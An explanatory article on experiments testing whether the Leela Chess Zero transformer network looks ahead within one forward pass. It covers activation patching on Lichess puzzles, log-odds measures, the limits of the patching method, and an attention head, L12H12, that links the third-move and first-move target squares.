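# Do chess-playing neural networks look ahead? Evidence from interventions on Leela Chess Zero

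## Leela Chess Zero and the question of look-ahead

Leela Chess Zero, or Lc0, is an open-source chess engine developed by volunteers and modeled on DeepMind's AlphaZero. It combines a neural network with a search program. Given a position, the network assigns a probability to each legal move and estimates the chances of winning. The search program uses these outputs to explore many possible continuations before the engine chooses a move. The network can also play without search. It performs one forward pass, a single run through its calculations from input to output, and plays the most probable move. Even this way, it is far stronger than most amateurs.

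That strength raises the question of how the network chooses a move within the pass. Human players and hand-written programs of comparable skill work through future moves and the opponent's replies. The network might do something similar in its layers, or training might only have taught it which moves tend to be good in which kinds of position, without working out any continuation. Erik Jenner, a researcher at UC Berkeley, described the two possibilities in roughly these terms in an interview with Filan (2024) in *38.3*, an episode of the podcast AXRP. Earlier that year, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues had reported in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that the network does look ahead in some positions. They use the name Leela for the network alone, without the search program, and studied a version called T82.

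### Sixty-four squares, sixty-four tokens

T82 is a transformer, the type of network behind today's large language models. A language model splits text into pieces called tokens and keeps a list of numbers, called a vector, for each one. Leela treats each of the board's 64 squares as a token, with a vector of 768 numbers. The input for a square records which piece stands on it, along with general facts such as castling rights. It also includes a fixed code for the other squares that some piece could reach from there in one move, so the network has some chess geometry built in. The input always shows the board from the side of the player to move, so the network doesn't have to learn White's and Black's play separately.

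Earlier Lc0 networks used convolutions, which pass information between neighbouring squares. According to Lc0's *Transformer Progress* (2024), information about a piece on h8 needed at least seven such steps to reach the opposite corner, a1, and those networks often missed ideas that involved distant squares. A transformer can pass information between any two squares in one step.

Leela has 15 layers. Each layer computes an update to every square's vector and adds it to what is already there. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Because every square keeps its own stream from the first layer to the last, an experimenter can stop at layer 10, say, replace the vector of one square, leave the other 63 alone, and let the remaining layers finish the calculation. (Leela also rescales the stream after each addition, an older design that complicates some techniques but not this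 one.)

Information travels between squares through attention heads, of which Leela has 24 per layer and 360 in all. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, set out the standard calculation. From each square's vector a head computes three shorter ones: a query q, a key k and a value v. It then compares the query of square i with the key of every square j, turns the results into weights that sum to one, and uses the weights to mix the values:

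eᵢⱼ = qᵢ·kⱼ / √d

aᵢⱼ = exp(eᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(eᵢₘ)

zᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors, which is 32 in Leela. The weight aᵢⱼ controls how much information flows from square j, which supplies the key, to square i, which supplies the query. Each head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 such weights, and the whole network has about 1.5 million. Leela also has a module called smolgen, which computes a further term for each eᵢⱼ from the position as a whole. In most language models a token can receive information only from earlier tokens, but in Leela any square can receive information from any other.

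Two output heads (a different use of the word) turn the final vectors into results. The value head condenses all 64 of them into three probabilities, for a win, a draw and a loss. The policy head produces the move probabilities, and its construction shaped the whole line of research. For each square it computes one vector for the square's role as the source of a move and another for its role as the target, the square where the piece lands. The score of a move is the product of the two:

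score(s → t) = sourceₛ · targetₜ

A softmax, the same exponential formula that normalises the attention weights, then converts the scores of all legal moves into probabilities. The score for moving a rook from d4 to h4 depends only on the final vectors at d4 and h4, although by then those vectors contain information from all over the board.

This suggested to Jenner and colleagues that if the network must bring everything relevant to the present move onto that move's squares, it may also keep information about later moves on the squares of those moves. They describe this as a guess. If it had been wrong, that would have shown little about whether the network looks ahead, because the network could have stored future moves somewhere else.

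Two details of the set-up matter for comparing studies. First, Jenner and colleagues report that the T82 network has 109 million parameters, while Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, report about 95 million. Second, the original network takes in the seven preceding positions as well as the current one. Jenner and colleagues wanted to feed it slightly altered positions, which have no real history, so they fine-tuned a copy to behave the same with or without a history. The copy plays as well as the original. Sandmann and colleagues mostly used the original.

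### Training on the results of search

Leela learned by imitating a search program, but this does not imply that it searches, as the details of its training show.

The Lc0 project generates training games by having the engine play itself, with each move chosen by Monte Carlo tree search. For every move a in a position, the search program stores three numbers: the prior P(a) from the policy head, the number of visits N(a) so far, and the average value Q(a) of the positions it has reached through that move. It repeatedly starts from the current position and follows the move with the highest

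Q(a) + c · P(a) · √(Σ N) / (1 + N(a))

where Σ N is the total number of visits to all moves in the position and c is a factor that grows slowly. The first term favours moves that have turned out well, and the second favours moves that the network suggested but the search has barely tried. On reaching a new position the program runs the network once to evaluate it, passes the result back up the path, and begins again.

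After hundreds of rounds, the visits concentrate on the better moves. Each move's share of the visits becomes its target probability for training the policy head, so a move that received 450 of 600 visits has a target of 0.75. The value head learns to predict who won the game. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes the play of the search-assisted engine as being "distilled back" into the network. T82 trained on stored search results that an earlier network had produced, rather than on searches of its own.

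The target contains only the proportions, not the lines that the search explored. Leela also could not copy the search procedure, because the search runs a whole network hundreds of times per move, while Leela makes one pass through 15 layers. It has to use some shorter calculation, and training rewards any that reproduces the proportions.

It is reasonable to expect a chess network to use rules of thumb. A knight fork, where one knight attacks two pieces at once, is often good, and a network can learn to favour it by recognising its shape. Some parts of Lc0 networks work by approximation. In a later network, BT4, the Lc0 team found an attention head that picks out which enemy pieces can move to a given square. In one position it wrongly picked out a knight on d4 as able to reach f6. The team explains that the head combines two simple facts, that knights and bishops can reach f6 and that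 d4 is a bishop's move away. This usually gives the right answer, so a reader of the attention map who had not seen the error might well have concluded that the head follows the rules for knight moves.

But the network might also learn something more like calculation. In a sharp position, moving one pawn can turn a winning sacrifice into a blunder, which changes the search results. Anything in the network that tracks the consequences of a move would help it match those results. Because the training procedure is compatible with both accounts, researchers turned to experiments on the network's internals.

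### How strong is one forward pass?

Leela's strength is usually given as a rating of over 2600 on Lichess, a free chess site. Jenner and colleagues took this figure from a Lichess bot that plays with the policy output alone and had passed 2600 in blitz and rapid games. The bot ran a slightly smaller network than T82, and they thought T82 was probably somewhat stronger.

Sandmann and colleagues later ran T82 itself on Lichess, where it received lower ratings of 2306 in bullet (the fastest games), 2099 in blitz and 2237 in rapid, each ±45 points. The comparison is imperfect because Lichess policy allowed their bot to play only other bots, and it often repeated the same games. In a separate tournament among networks, T82 was rated 2268, with another Lc0 policy network fixed at 2292 as the reference point. "Over 2600" therefore seems too high for T82, the network used in the experiments.

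None of these ratings come from FIDE, the international chess federation, which rates players on their games in official tournaments and sets 2500 as the threshold for its grandmaster title. A rating only measures results against a particular pool of opponents under a particular formula, as Monroe and colleagues also note, so there is no fixed conversion from one system to another. Jenner and colleagues estimate playing strength only in words, as clearly weaker than the best humans but far better than most amateurs.

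Puzzles bear more directly on look-ahead because their solutions usually depend on a sequence of moves. Sandmann and colleagues tested T82 on 10,000 Lichess puzzles and counted a puzzle as solved only if the network found every move for its side or delivered checkmate. T82 solved 88.6% of them, using one forward pass per move.

The value head can also pick moves if an outside program makes each legal move in turn, has the network evaluate the resulting position, and plays the move with the best result. In its own puzzle tests, Lc0 (2024) found that this method typically rated about 150 points higher than the policy head. But as Monroe and Chalmers point out, this is already a search one move deep. The policy head is therefore better for studying what the network does unaided.

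### A knight sacrifice on g6

Jenner and colleagues illustrate their experiments with one puzzle. White is to move, and the Black king is in the corner on h8. White's only winning move is to put a knight on g6, where it gives check but a pawn can take it. Black has to take it, because White's queen covers the king's escape square, g8. The capture moves the pawn off the h-file, the column in front of the king. White's rook then moves from d4 to h4 and gives checkmate.

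In research on Leela, a "move" is one turn by one player, which programmers call a ply, though chess players often count a turn by each side as one move. In this puzzle, the researchers count knight to g6 as the first move, the pawn's capture as the second, and rook to h4 as the third. The first-move target is g6 and the third-move target is h4. The whole sequence is the principal variation, the best line of play for both sides. "Mate in two" keeps its ordinary meaning of two moves by the winning side, so this mate in two takes three moves by the researchers' count.

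The knight move makes a good test because it looks bad at first. A player who counted pieces right after the pawn captured the knight would find White a knight down. The move works because the rook later reaches h4, which has not happened yet when Leela has to choose.

### Three explanations for the same move

Leela might arrive at knight to g6 by **look-ahead**, which Jenner and colleagues use to mean that the network represents specific later moves of a line and uses them to choose the current one. This can be tested in two ways. Before White has moved, the network's activations (the numbers it computes along the way) should already contain information about the rook going to h4. Interfering with that information should also make knight to g6 less likely, by more than similar interference elsewhere. The definition deliberately allows for different ways of doing the calculation. As Jenner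 explained to Filan, the network might start from an attractive checkmate and work back to the move that prepares it, or it might start from candidate moves and evaluate each by its follow-up.

**Search** is a stronger claim than look-ahead, because it means that the network compares several possible lines before choosing. A network could look ahead without searching, for instance by following a single promising line and falling back on some safe move if the line fails. If a network searches, it should contain traces of the alternatives as well, including lines it ends up rejecting. It should also keep its evaluation high when a position offers two separate wins and only one is disrupted, and lower it when both are. Jenner and colleagues looked at a single line in each puzzle and do not claim to have shown search.

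On the third account, the network recognises a **multi-move pattern**, a configuration of the current board that signals a good move because of what usually follows, without working out any line of play. For example, when the enemy king is in the corner, the queen covers g8 and a rook can reach the h-file, knight to g6 tends to win. Training would also have taught the network many exceptions, such as when an enemy knight guards h4.

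This makes the evidence harder to interpret. A good pattern also depends on whether the rook can get to h4, so the pattern account and the look-ahead account both predict that information about h4 will matter to the choice of knight to g6. Their predictions differ for unfamiliar positions. Suppose Black has a bishop on d2 that can drop back to h6 and block the rook's check, and no training game contained such a block. A network that relied on the pattern would still recommend the sacrifice, while one that worked through the line could find the bishop's reply using what it had learned about bishops in general.

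The boundary between recognizing a pattern and looking ahead is not sharp, either. A pattern might apply only to these exact squares, to any rook mate along the edge of the board, or to any check that a defender could block. The more general the pattern, the more it resembles a procedure for working out consequences.

### Measuring an effect in log odds

Most of the experiments change something inside Leela and record what happens to the probability p of the correct move. They report the change in log odds, which are

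log(p / (1 − p))

with the natural logarithm. A probability of 50% has log odds of 0, 90% has about 2.2, and 10% has about −2.2. The log-odds reduction is the value before the intervention minus the value after it.

In the best-known result of Jenner and colleagues, replacing the network's activations on the target square of the third move reduced the log odds of the correct move by an average of 1.88. If the correct move starts at 50%, a reduction of that size lowers its log odds from 0 to −1.88. Its odds are then e^(−1.88), or about 0.153 to 1, which gives a probability of 0.153 / 1.153, or about 13%.

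The same reduction of 1.88 in log odds takes a move from 90% to 58%, or from 5% to 0.8%, which are drops of 32 and about 4 percentage points. Log odds are useful because they match how the network turns scores into probabilities. If an intervention lowers the score of the correct move by 1.88 and leaves every other score alone, the log odds fall by exactly 1.88, whatever the starting probability. The measure also works for the value head, with p as the probability of winning.

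The reduction in any one position can differ a lot from the average. Jenner told Filan that the effects tend to be large where they occur, often lowering a move's probability from 50% or 60% to about 10%, but that some puzzles show almost no effect.

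## Patching one square at a time

The average reduction of 1.88 comes from activation patching, a standard way to find out which parts of a network carry which information. An experimenter runs the network on one input and saves its activations, then runs it on a slightly different input and replaces one activation with its saved value. If the output changes, that activation carried some of the difference between the two inputs, and later layers used it.

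Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain the method with a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in". Overwriting its activations with ones from "The Louvre is in" shows which parts of the model process the landmark. Overwriting them with ones from an Italian version of the phrase shows which parts represent the language. An older technique, ablation, often sets an activation to zero, which removes all the information it carries. With patching, the experimenter chooses what to change, which determines what the experiment can find.

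In chess, the original position is called the clean board, and the second input is an altered version of it called the corrupted board. Jenner and colleagues needed puzzles that were hard to solve by rules of thumb, and an edit to each puzzle that spoiled the solution for a non-obvious reason. They used a much weaker network to help find both.

### Choosing the puzzles

Lichess generates its puzzles automatically from games between people. In each puzzle, the player to move has an advantage that only one move preserves, and Lichess supplies the principal variation. Jenner and colleagues began with 900,000 puzzles whose principal variation was at least three moves long.

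The weaker network, Little Demon 2, is a convolutional member of the Lc0 family with 390,000 parameters, about 1/280 of Leela's size. The researchers discarded a puzzle if Little Demon 2 gave more than 10% probability to any of the player's moves in the principal variation. In the example puzzle, both the knight's move to g6 and the rook's move to h4 therefore had to be hard for it to find.

They also discarded a puzzle if Leela gave less than 50% to any of those moves. When Leela fails a puzzle, it may still be following some line, but an experimenter would not know which of the many wrong lines to look for. Finally, they kept only puzzles where Little Demon 2 gave at least 50% to the opponent's reply. If the opponent had two reasonable replies, the player's third move might depend on which one was played, so there would be no single move to look for.

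This left about 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5% of the original set. Jenner and colleagues removed most of the others because the small network could solve them. They chose the thresholds by looking through some puzzles by hand, and report that they did not adjust the thresholds to improve the later results. They could have used Lichess's difficulty ratings, but those are based on people's attempts, and puzzles that are hard for people need not be hard for a network.

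The resulting set contains only puzzles that Leela solves and Little Demon 2 does not, so it is far from a sample of ordinary chess positions. Experiments on it concern what Leela has learned beyond the small network's abilities. The researchers do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position.

Leela also takes earlier positions as input, which complicates patching. The researchers first tried filling these history inputs with zeros, copies of the current position, or an invented but legal sequence. This usually changed Leela's output little, but in some positions it changed the output a lot, for reasons they could not identify. In those positions, a patching experiment would have mixed the effect of the edit with the effect of the false history. They then fine-tuned their copy of T82 to work without the history. Some attention heads they had already interpreted seemed to do the same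 job afterward, although they describe this only as an informal observation.

### Editing the board

For each puzzle a program generated a few hundred candidate boards. Each differed from the original by one edit, which could be any of the following:

- adding a pawn of either colour on an empty square
- removing a pawn
- moving a piece other than a pawn to any empty square

The program dropped illegal positions, such as those in which the side that has just moved is in check. The researchers used only these three kinds of edit to keep the number of candidates manageable, and they almost always yielded a suitable board.

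The program kept a candidate only if the edit lowered Leela's probability for the previously correct move to below 10%. That probability started at 50% or more, so its log odds had to fall by at least 2.2.

The program also rejected an edit if it lowered the log odds that the small network, Little Demon 2, gave the same move by more than 0.2. For instance, if Little Demon 2 gave the move 5% before the edit, it had to give it at least 4.1% afterward. This removed edits that obviously spoil the move, such as placing an enemy pawn where it attacks the square the player's piece will move to.

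Some edits lower the probability of a good move only because they create a better one. If an edit lets the player take the enemy queen for nothing, a knight sacrifice is no longer the best move, even if the sacrifice still works. The program therefore also rejected any edit that raised Leela's win probability minus its loss probability by more than 0.1.

From the candidates that remained, the program picked the one that changed the small network's probabilities least, across all moves. It measured the change by the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P(a) and Q(a) are the probabilities of move a on the clean and corrupted boards, and M(a) is their average, this is

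JS(P, Q) = ½ Σₐ P(a) log(P(a)/M(a)) + ½ Σₐ Q(a) log(Q(a)/M(a))

It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart.

In the knight puzzle, the edited square is h6, which lies on the h-file between h4, where the rook will land, and h8, where the Black king stands. On the clean board h6 must be empty, since otherwise the rook could not give mate, so the edit puts a piece or pawn there, which shields the king from the rook. The knight can still give check on g6, and a pawn can still take it, but the rook's check at the end no longer works.

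These filters use Leela's probability for the first move, its evaluation of the position, and the output of the small network, but not the square of the third move. If h4 turns out to matter inside Leela, the filters did not directly cause that result, although they do favour certain kinds of edit over others.

### The patch

The researchers run Leela on the corrupted board and save the residual-stream vector of every square at every layer. They then run it on the clean board, replace one square's vector at one layer with the saved one, and record how much the log-odds of the correct move fall.

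Patching each of the 64 squares at each of the 15 layers takes 960 passes through the network per puzzle, or about 21.6 million for the whole set. The network is small enough that Jenner and colleagues could run all their experiments in about a day on one fast graphics processor.

A patch can only have an effect if the two vectors differ. Before the first layer, the boards differ only on the edited square (or on two squares, if the edit moved a piece). Replacing the vector there makes the network process the corrupted board, so the log odds must fall by the full amount, which is at least 2.2 because of the filters. The score for knight to g6 depends directly on the final vector of g6, so the first-move target should matter in the last layers.

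The architecture does not determine what happens in between. Information about h6 could move directly to g6, or it could spread thinly over many squares.

### From h6 to h4 to g6

In the knight puzzle, patching h6 has the largest effect in the early layers. In the middle layers h4, where the rook would land on the third move, becomes important, and in the late layers g6 has the largest effect. So when the boards differ by a blocker on h6, much of the effect of that difference on Leela's choice passes through its activations on h4, even though White has not moved yet.

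The averages over all 22,500 puzzles follow the same order. The average reduction for the third-move target at layer 10 is 1.88 (± 0.04).

To judge the size of this effect, Jenner and colleagues compared it with the effects of patching other squares. In each puzzle, they excluded the corrupted square and the targets of the first and third moves, then took the largest effect among the remaining 61 squares. At layer 10, these largest effects averaged 0.55 ± 0.01. A reduction of 0.55 lowers a probability of 50% to about 37%, whereas a reduction of 1.88 lowers it to 13%.

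This comparison favors the other squares. The puzzle's solution fixes the third-move target in advance, while the strongest of the 61 squares is selected separately in each puzzle by the size of its effect, so it might be b3 in one position and f7 in the next. Even so, the average effect of the third-move target is more than three times as large.

The 61 squares also serve as a control for damage unrelated to look-ahead. Any patch gives the later layers a set of vectors that do not quite fit together, and this alone might make Leela less confident in the right move. If this were the only cause, the choice of square should matter much less. The effect also does not seem to simply spread from the edited square to its surroundings, because in the knight puzzle the 61 squares include h5 and h7, which are next to the edited square, and h8, where the king stands.

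The third-move target matters most around layers 10 and 11, and after layer 12 the first-move target matters more. One attention head in layer 12, L12H12, appears to move some of the information from the third-move target to the first-move target.

The error margins are two standard errors of the mean, and they are small because the dataset is large. The researchers point out that unknown systematic errors could be much larger. The margins also do not measure how much the effect varies between puzzles. Jenner told Filan that he and his colleagues examined some of the puzzles that showed no effect by hand. They could explain many of them, but he accepted that explanations found afterwards might not convince anyone else. He guessed that Leela always does some look-ahead, and that in these puzzles simpler rules are enough to settle the move. Patching cannot distinguish such puzzles from ones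 in which Leela does not look ahead at all.

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) repeated the experiment on the same network and puzzle collection and obtained similar curves. Cruz also explained why the effect of the "other" squares rises sharply in the last layer. The rise usually comes from the square to which Leela would move on the corrupted board. In that layer, the square's vector supports a high score for that move, so patching the vector into the clean pass shifts probability from the correct move to the corrupted-board move.

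Log odds can thus drop either because the patch removes support for the correct move or because it adds support for another one. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the same ambiguity in measures based on the log probability of the right answer.

### What happens to the evaluation

Jenner and colleagues repeated their patching experiments with the value head's output, using the log odds of Leela's estimated probability of winning, and found broadly the same pattern as with the policy head.

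Patching h4 lowers Leela's estimate of White's chances, which suggests that the patch disrupts something that makes the position winning. If the patch had only made another winning move look attractive, the estimate would have stayed high.

The value head takes 32 numbers from each of the 64 squares and passes all 2,048 through a small network, whereas the policy head uses two squares per move. The importance of the third-move target therefore doesn't depend on how the policy head pairs squares.

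This is still weaker evidence than a replication in a second network would be. Both heads use the output of the same 15 layers, which do most of the computation, so the researchers expected the results to agree.

### The opponent's move and the starting squares

If Leela works through a line of play, we might expect the opponent's reply to matter too. We can't check this in the knight puzzle, because Black's pawn captures on g6, the square the knight has just moved to. Most of the dataset has the same problem. The first two moves land on the same square in 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% before filtering. Often the player sacrifices a piece and the opponent takes it. Little Demon 2 is probably especially bad at such sacrifices, so the filter lets many of them through.

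In the other 17% of puzzles, roughly 3,800, the opponent's piece lands on a separate square. That square is counted among the "other" squares, whose effect stays far below that of the first-move target. So the opponent's move alone doesn't explain why the first-move target matters in late layers. Cruz likewise found no significant direct effect from patching the square of the opponent's reply when that square was separate.

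Jenner and colleagues suggest two reasons for this. The reply may be too obvious to need much computation, since they selected puzzles in which even the small network finds it. Or removing the opponent's best reply may not lower Leela's rating of the first move. If Leela no longer accounted for the pawn's capture, it would rate the knight's move to g6 at least as highly as before.

A third possibility is that patching fails to detect Leela's use of the reply. A patch transfers only what differs between the two boards. With a blocker on h6, Black's natural answer to the knight check is still to take with the pawn. If Leela represents this capture the same way on both boards, patching it will change nothing, however much Leela relies on it. The lack of an effect is therefore poor evidence that Leela does not use the reply. Cruz used trained classifiers instead of patches and could read the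 opponent's move from Leela's activations.

Patching has much less effect on starting squares than on targets, for the first move as well as the third. This is harder to explain, because Leela could presumably store "this rook goes to h4" just as well on d4, where the rook begins. Starting squares normally belong to the group of 61, so at layer 10 their average effect can't be much above 0.55. The policy head doesn't explain the difference, since it depends on both squares. Jenner and colleagues say they do not know the cause. Cruz sorted the puzzles in which the first two moves share a target by how their starting squares overlapped with the other squares in the line, and the results hardly varied between the groups.

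### Stronger effects in sacrifices

The effect of the third-move target is weaker when the first two moves land on different squares. Puzzles where those moves land on the same square make up 83% of the dataset, so the average of 1.88 mostly reflects them. The average for these same-square puzzles must be between 1.88 and 2.27, and it would be 2.27 if all the other puzzles showed no effect.

Cruz further divided the puzzles by which moves landed on the same square. The third-move effect was smallest when the third move landed on the square the opponent had just moved to, as in a recapture. It was larger when all three moves went to different squares, and largest when the opponent's reply landed on the first move's target square and the player then moved elsewhere, as in the knight puzzle.

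Jenner and colleagues suggest two explanations. Sacrifices may require more look-ahead than other combinations, or some components of Leela may have specialised in them. If the second is right, Leela might have several narrower mechanisms, with the one for sacrifices having the clearest effect. A general procedure that worked through every line in the same way would have no obvious reason to depend on whether two moves share a square. But such a procedure could still have more influence on the output in sacrifice positions, because those are where a glance at the board is most misleading, so the averages are consistent with both explanations.

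### Necessary and sufficient information

Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the direction of a patch determines what it tests. Copying an activation from the corrupted pass into the clean one tests whether the clean activation was necessary for the right answer, while copying from clean to corrupted tests whether it is sufficient to restore that answer. Neither result implies the other. Jenner and colleagues patched from corrupted to clean, so their experiment tests necessity.

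That direction suits a chess combination. The knight sacrifice works only if the rook can reach h4, nothing blocks the h-file, and the queen covers g8. Spoiling any one of these conditions makes the sacrifice fail, so this kind of patch can find each of them. The reverse patch would put the clean vector for h4 into a pass on the corrupted board. It might well have no effect, since information on other squares could still rule out the sacrifice.

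Patching from corrupted to clean is bad at detecting information that is stored in more than one place. If Leela stored the same fact on two squares, and either copy were enough, patching one square would have little effect. In language models, researchers have found components that compensate when another component fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case where they compensated for about 70% of what was lost. So a small effect from patching a square, such as a starting square, does not prove that the square lacks the information.

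Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, worked out what separates the two directions mathematically. Applied to chess, let Y(u, v) be the log odds of the correct move when the vector for h4 comes from board v and everything else comes from board u, with 1 for the clean board and 0 for the corrupted one. Then

corrupted-to-clean effect = Y(1,1) − Y(1,0)

clean-to-corrupted effect = Y(0,1) − Y(0,0)

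interaction = Y(1,1) − Y(1,0) − Y(0,1) + Y(0,0)

The interaction is the first effect minus the second. It measures how much the influence of h4 depends on what the rest of the network contains.

Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose the log odds are 1.0 on the clean board and fall to −0.9 when the vector for h4 is replaced with the one from the corrupted board. On the corrupted board they are −3.0, and restoring the clean vector for h4 does not change them. The corrupted-to-clean effect is 1.9 and the reverse effect is zero, so the interaction is 1.9. In this example, h4 contributes 1.9 to the decision only when the other squares also favour the sacrifice.

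Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that the interaction is small when the two inputs produce similar activations, or when the later layers respond almost linearly. They ranked the attention heads of language models by each type of effect. The rank correlation between the two lists was 0.996 when the prompts differed only in whether a word was singular or plural, but it fell as low as 0.10 in a larger model on a task with less similar prompts.

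Jenner and colleagues picked each edit because it changed Leela's choice of move, so even a single edit to the board may change the activations a good deal by the middle layers. We therefore can't safely assume that the interaction is small, and the 1.88 is best read as the damage from corrupting one square while the others are intact.

### Mixtures that no real position produces

A patched pass also combines activations that no single position would produce together. The network computed the vector on h4 from a board where the h-file is blocked, and the other 63 from a board where it is open.

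Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that mixing natural activations can produce an activation outside the natural range. In their simplest case, all natural activations lie within a circle of radius r. The points (r, 0) and (0, r), measured from the centre, are both on the edge. Combining the first coordinate of the first point with the second coordinate of the second gives (r, r), which is outside the circle because it is r√2 from the centre.

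This is often harmless, because the unnatural part may not affect later layers. But it can also activate pathways that play no role on real inputs. The output may then change as the experimenter predicted, but for a reason unrelated to how the network normally works. Grant and colleagues demonstrated this in artificial examples. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) has since provided cases where the misleading interventions are known, so researchers can test methods for detecting them.

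The comparison with the 61 other squares is some evidence that unnatural mixtures of activations don't fully explain Leela's results. Patches on those squares also create such mixtures, and they do much less harm. But the vector on h4 may differ more between the two boards than the other vectors do, which would make the patch there a bigger disturbance. Filan suggested to Jenner measuring the loss in performance relative to how much activation an intervention changes. The averages of 1.88 and 0.55 aren't adjusted in this way. However, an unusually large difference on h4 would itself need an explanation, because the edit was on h6.

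### The influence of the chosen edits

Patching results hold only for the inputs and corruptions used, so Heimersheim and Nanda recommend trying several kinds. Jenner and colleagues used one corruption per puzzle. They selected edits that ruin the correct move without affecting the output of a network that cannot solve the puzzle. This biases the selection, because many such edits probably leave the first move looking sound but spoil something later in the line, as the blocker on h6 does.

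A different edit could give the Black king an escape on g8, so that Black would no longer need to take the knight. The two boards would then differ in the opponent's reply, and g8 might be the square that mattered. Grouping such edits by which move of the line they spoil would better test whether Leela keeps track of the opponent's options.

Leela solved all of the selected puzzles, which are 2.5% of a collection that already favours tactical positions. Most moves in a chess game are quieter, with no forced line to follow. The average of 1.88 on these puzzles therefore doesn't show how many of Leela's moves depend on look-ahead.

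### What might be stored on h4

A patch can show that a square holds important information without showing what that information is. To simulate the position after Black's reply, Leela would need to represent a Black pawn on g6, an empty square on h7 and a White knight that has left the board, and then place the rook on h4. Much less information would be enough to produce the patching result. The vector on h4 might contain only the fact that a rook there would give mate once the pawn has moved. It might contain something even simpler, such as the fact that only a pawn stands between h4 and the king, which is true of the current board but false when the blocker is on h6.

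These three possibilities differ in how much they involve the future. A complete future board would be strong evidence that Leela simulates the line. The fact about the rook's mate is a consequence of a specific later move, which is what Jenner and colleagues mean by look-ahead. The fact about the h-file could just as well be one condition in a learned multi-move pattern. Patching h4 would do the same damage in all three cases.

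Jenner accepted in the interview with Filan that the interventions need some interpretation before they count as evidence of look-ahead. He argued that the effects are large and specific, and that he and his colleagues could think of no other good explanation. A learned multi-move pattern could still explain the effects. To distinguish it from look-ahead, researchers have to find out what Leela does with the information once it has reached h4.

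## Attention heads that link future and present moves

In the knight puzzle, the square with the largest patching effect changes from h4 to g6 around layer 12. Attention heads carry information between squares, so Jenner and colleagues looked for one that connects these two.

### Patching 360 heads

The researchers used the same pairs of clean and corrupted boards as before, but patched the output of one attention head instead of the vector of one square.

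L12H12 (head 12 of layer 12) had a much larger average effect than any of the other 359 heads. The 15 layers are numbered from 0, so only two come after it. The head matters about as much to Leela's evaluation, and disrupting it lowers the log odds of winning by 0.49 on average. Another head, L14H3, stands out even more in its effect on the evaluation.

A reduction of about 0.5 is far smaller than the 1.88 that came from patching the third-move target at layer 10, which suggests that L12H12 carries only some of the information that makes h4 important. The difference does not measure how much of the information travels by other routes, because later heads may partly compensate for a damaged one.

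### One weight among 4,096

Patching a whole head shows that it matters, but not what it does. Vasil Georgiev, one of the researchers, first noticed L12H12 and guessed its role from its attention weights. In this head, the first-move target (the query, which receives information) often attends strongly to the third-move target (the key, which supplies it). In the knight puzzle, this attention weight controls how much information goes from h4 to g6.

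In 29.8% of the puzzles, this weight is the largest of the head's 4,096. If the largest weight fell on a random pair of squares, this would happen in about one puzzle in 4,000. The comparison is crude because attention weights aren't random, but the gap is very wide.

To test whether this connection affects Leela's choice, the researchers set the one weight to zero. What L12H12 delivers to g6 is a sum over all the squares that supply information:

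z(g6) = a(g6, h4) · v(h4) + Σ a(g6, j) · v(j), with the sum running over every square j except h4

The ablation deletes only the first term, changing just one of the network's 1.5 million attention weights.

In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting this weight to zero lowered the correct move's log odds by over 1.5. A reduction of 1.5 would lower a move's probability from 50% to 18%. The researchers then did the opposite, keeping this weight and setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero, and found a much smaller effect. The weights for each of the 64 query squares sum to 1, so this second test removed at least 63/64 of the head's total attention. Jenner told Filan that completely switching off another head chosen at random has very little effect.

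Unlike patching, this ablation needs no corrupted board, so the way the researchers chose their edits can't explain the result. But the later layers may almost never receive a zero from this connection, and some of the damage could come from that. Replacing the weight with its average over many positions would be a gentler test. However, zeroing the other 4,095 weights is at least as unnatural, and it does much less damage.

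An effect concentrated in one head is not in itself a sign of look-ahead. *One attention head carries knight forks*, a 2026 post by the developer of software for studying chess transformers, describes a similar result in Maia-3, a network that predicts human moves. Across hundreds of knight forks, switching off one head caused a loss of 2.78 logits (the raw scores that go into the softmax), while switching off any other head in its layer caused a loss of no more than 0.14. A network could find forks by their shape alone, so L12H12 is interesting because of which two squares it connects.

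### Puzzles where the connection matters little

The same result means that in most of the puzzles, perhaps almost 90%, removing the weight lowered the log odds by less than 1.5. The connection from h4 to g6 in L12H12 can't be the only way future moves affect Leela's choice, unless they affect it in only a minority of these positions. Other heads could carry the same information, several heads could carry copies of it so that removing one has little effect, or the information could reach the first-move target in a different layer. Jenner and colleagues expect other heads to be involved, and Cruz found two candidates, L12H17 and L13H3, in longer lines.

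The comparison reverses in the 17% of puzzles where the first two moves land on different squares. In these puzzles, removing the other 4,095 weights has a larger effect than removing the one between the third-move and first-move targets. Removing those other weights also has a larger effect here than it does on average over the whole dataset. Jenner and colleagues suggest that L12H12 may have a different function in these puzzles, though probably a less important one, since patching the whole head also has much less effect.

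Cruz patched the heads separately for each type of three-move puzzle. L12H12 had its largest average effect, 0.73, when the first two moves landed on the same square and the third landed on another, as in the knight puzzle. In these puzzles, the connection between the two targets was especially important when the line ended in checkmate. When all three moves landed on the same square, two heads in layer 11 mattered more. When the first two moves landed on different squares, no single head had a strong effect.

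Patching the third-move target square still has some effect in those puzzles, so information from it must reach other squares. It may pass through many heads that each carry a little, which testing one head at a time would miss.

In the puzzles where L12H12 works best, the first and second moves share a target square, which makes the head's role harder to interpret. In the knight puzzle, the knight lands on g6 and Black's pawn captures it there. Information that flows from h4 to g6 could support the knight move directly, or it could mark the capture as a mistake because the rook then gives mate. To separate the two, Jenner and colleagues used the puzzles where the squares differ and removed the weight from the third-move target to the second-move target. This had even less effect than removing the weight to the first-move target, and they concluded that the first move's square is probably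 the one that matters. But L12H12 does little in those puzzles, so they are weak evidence about its role in the other 83%.

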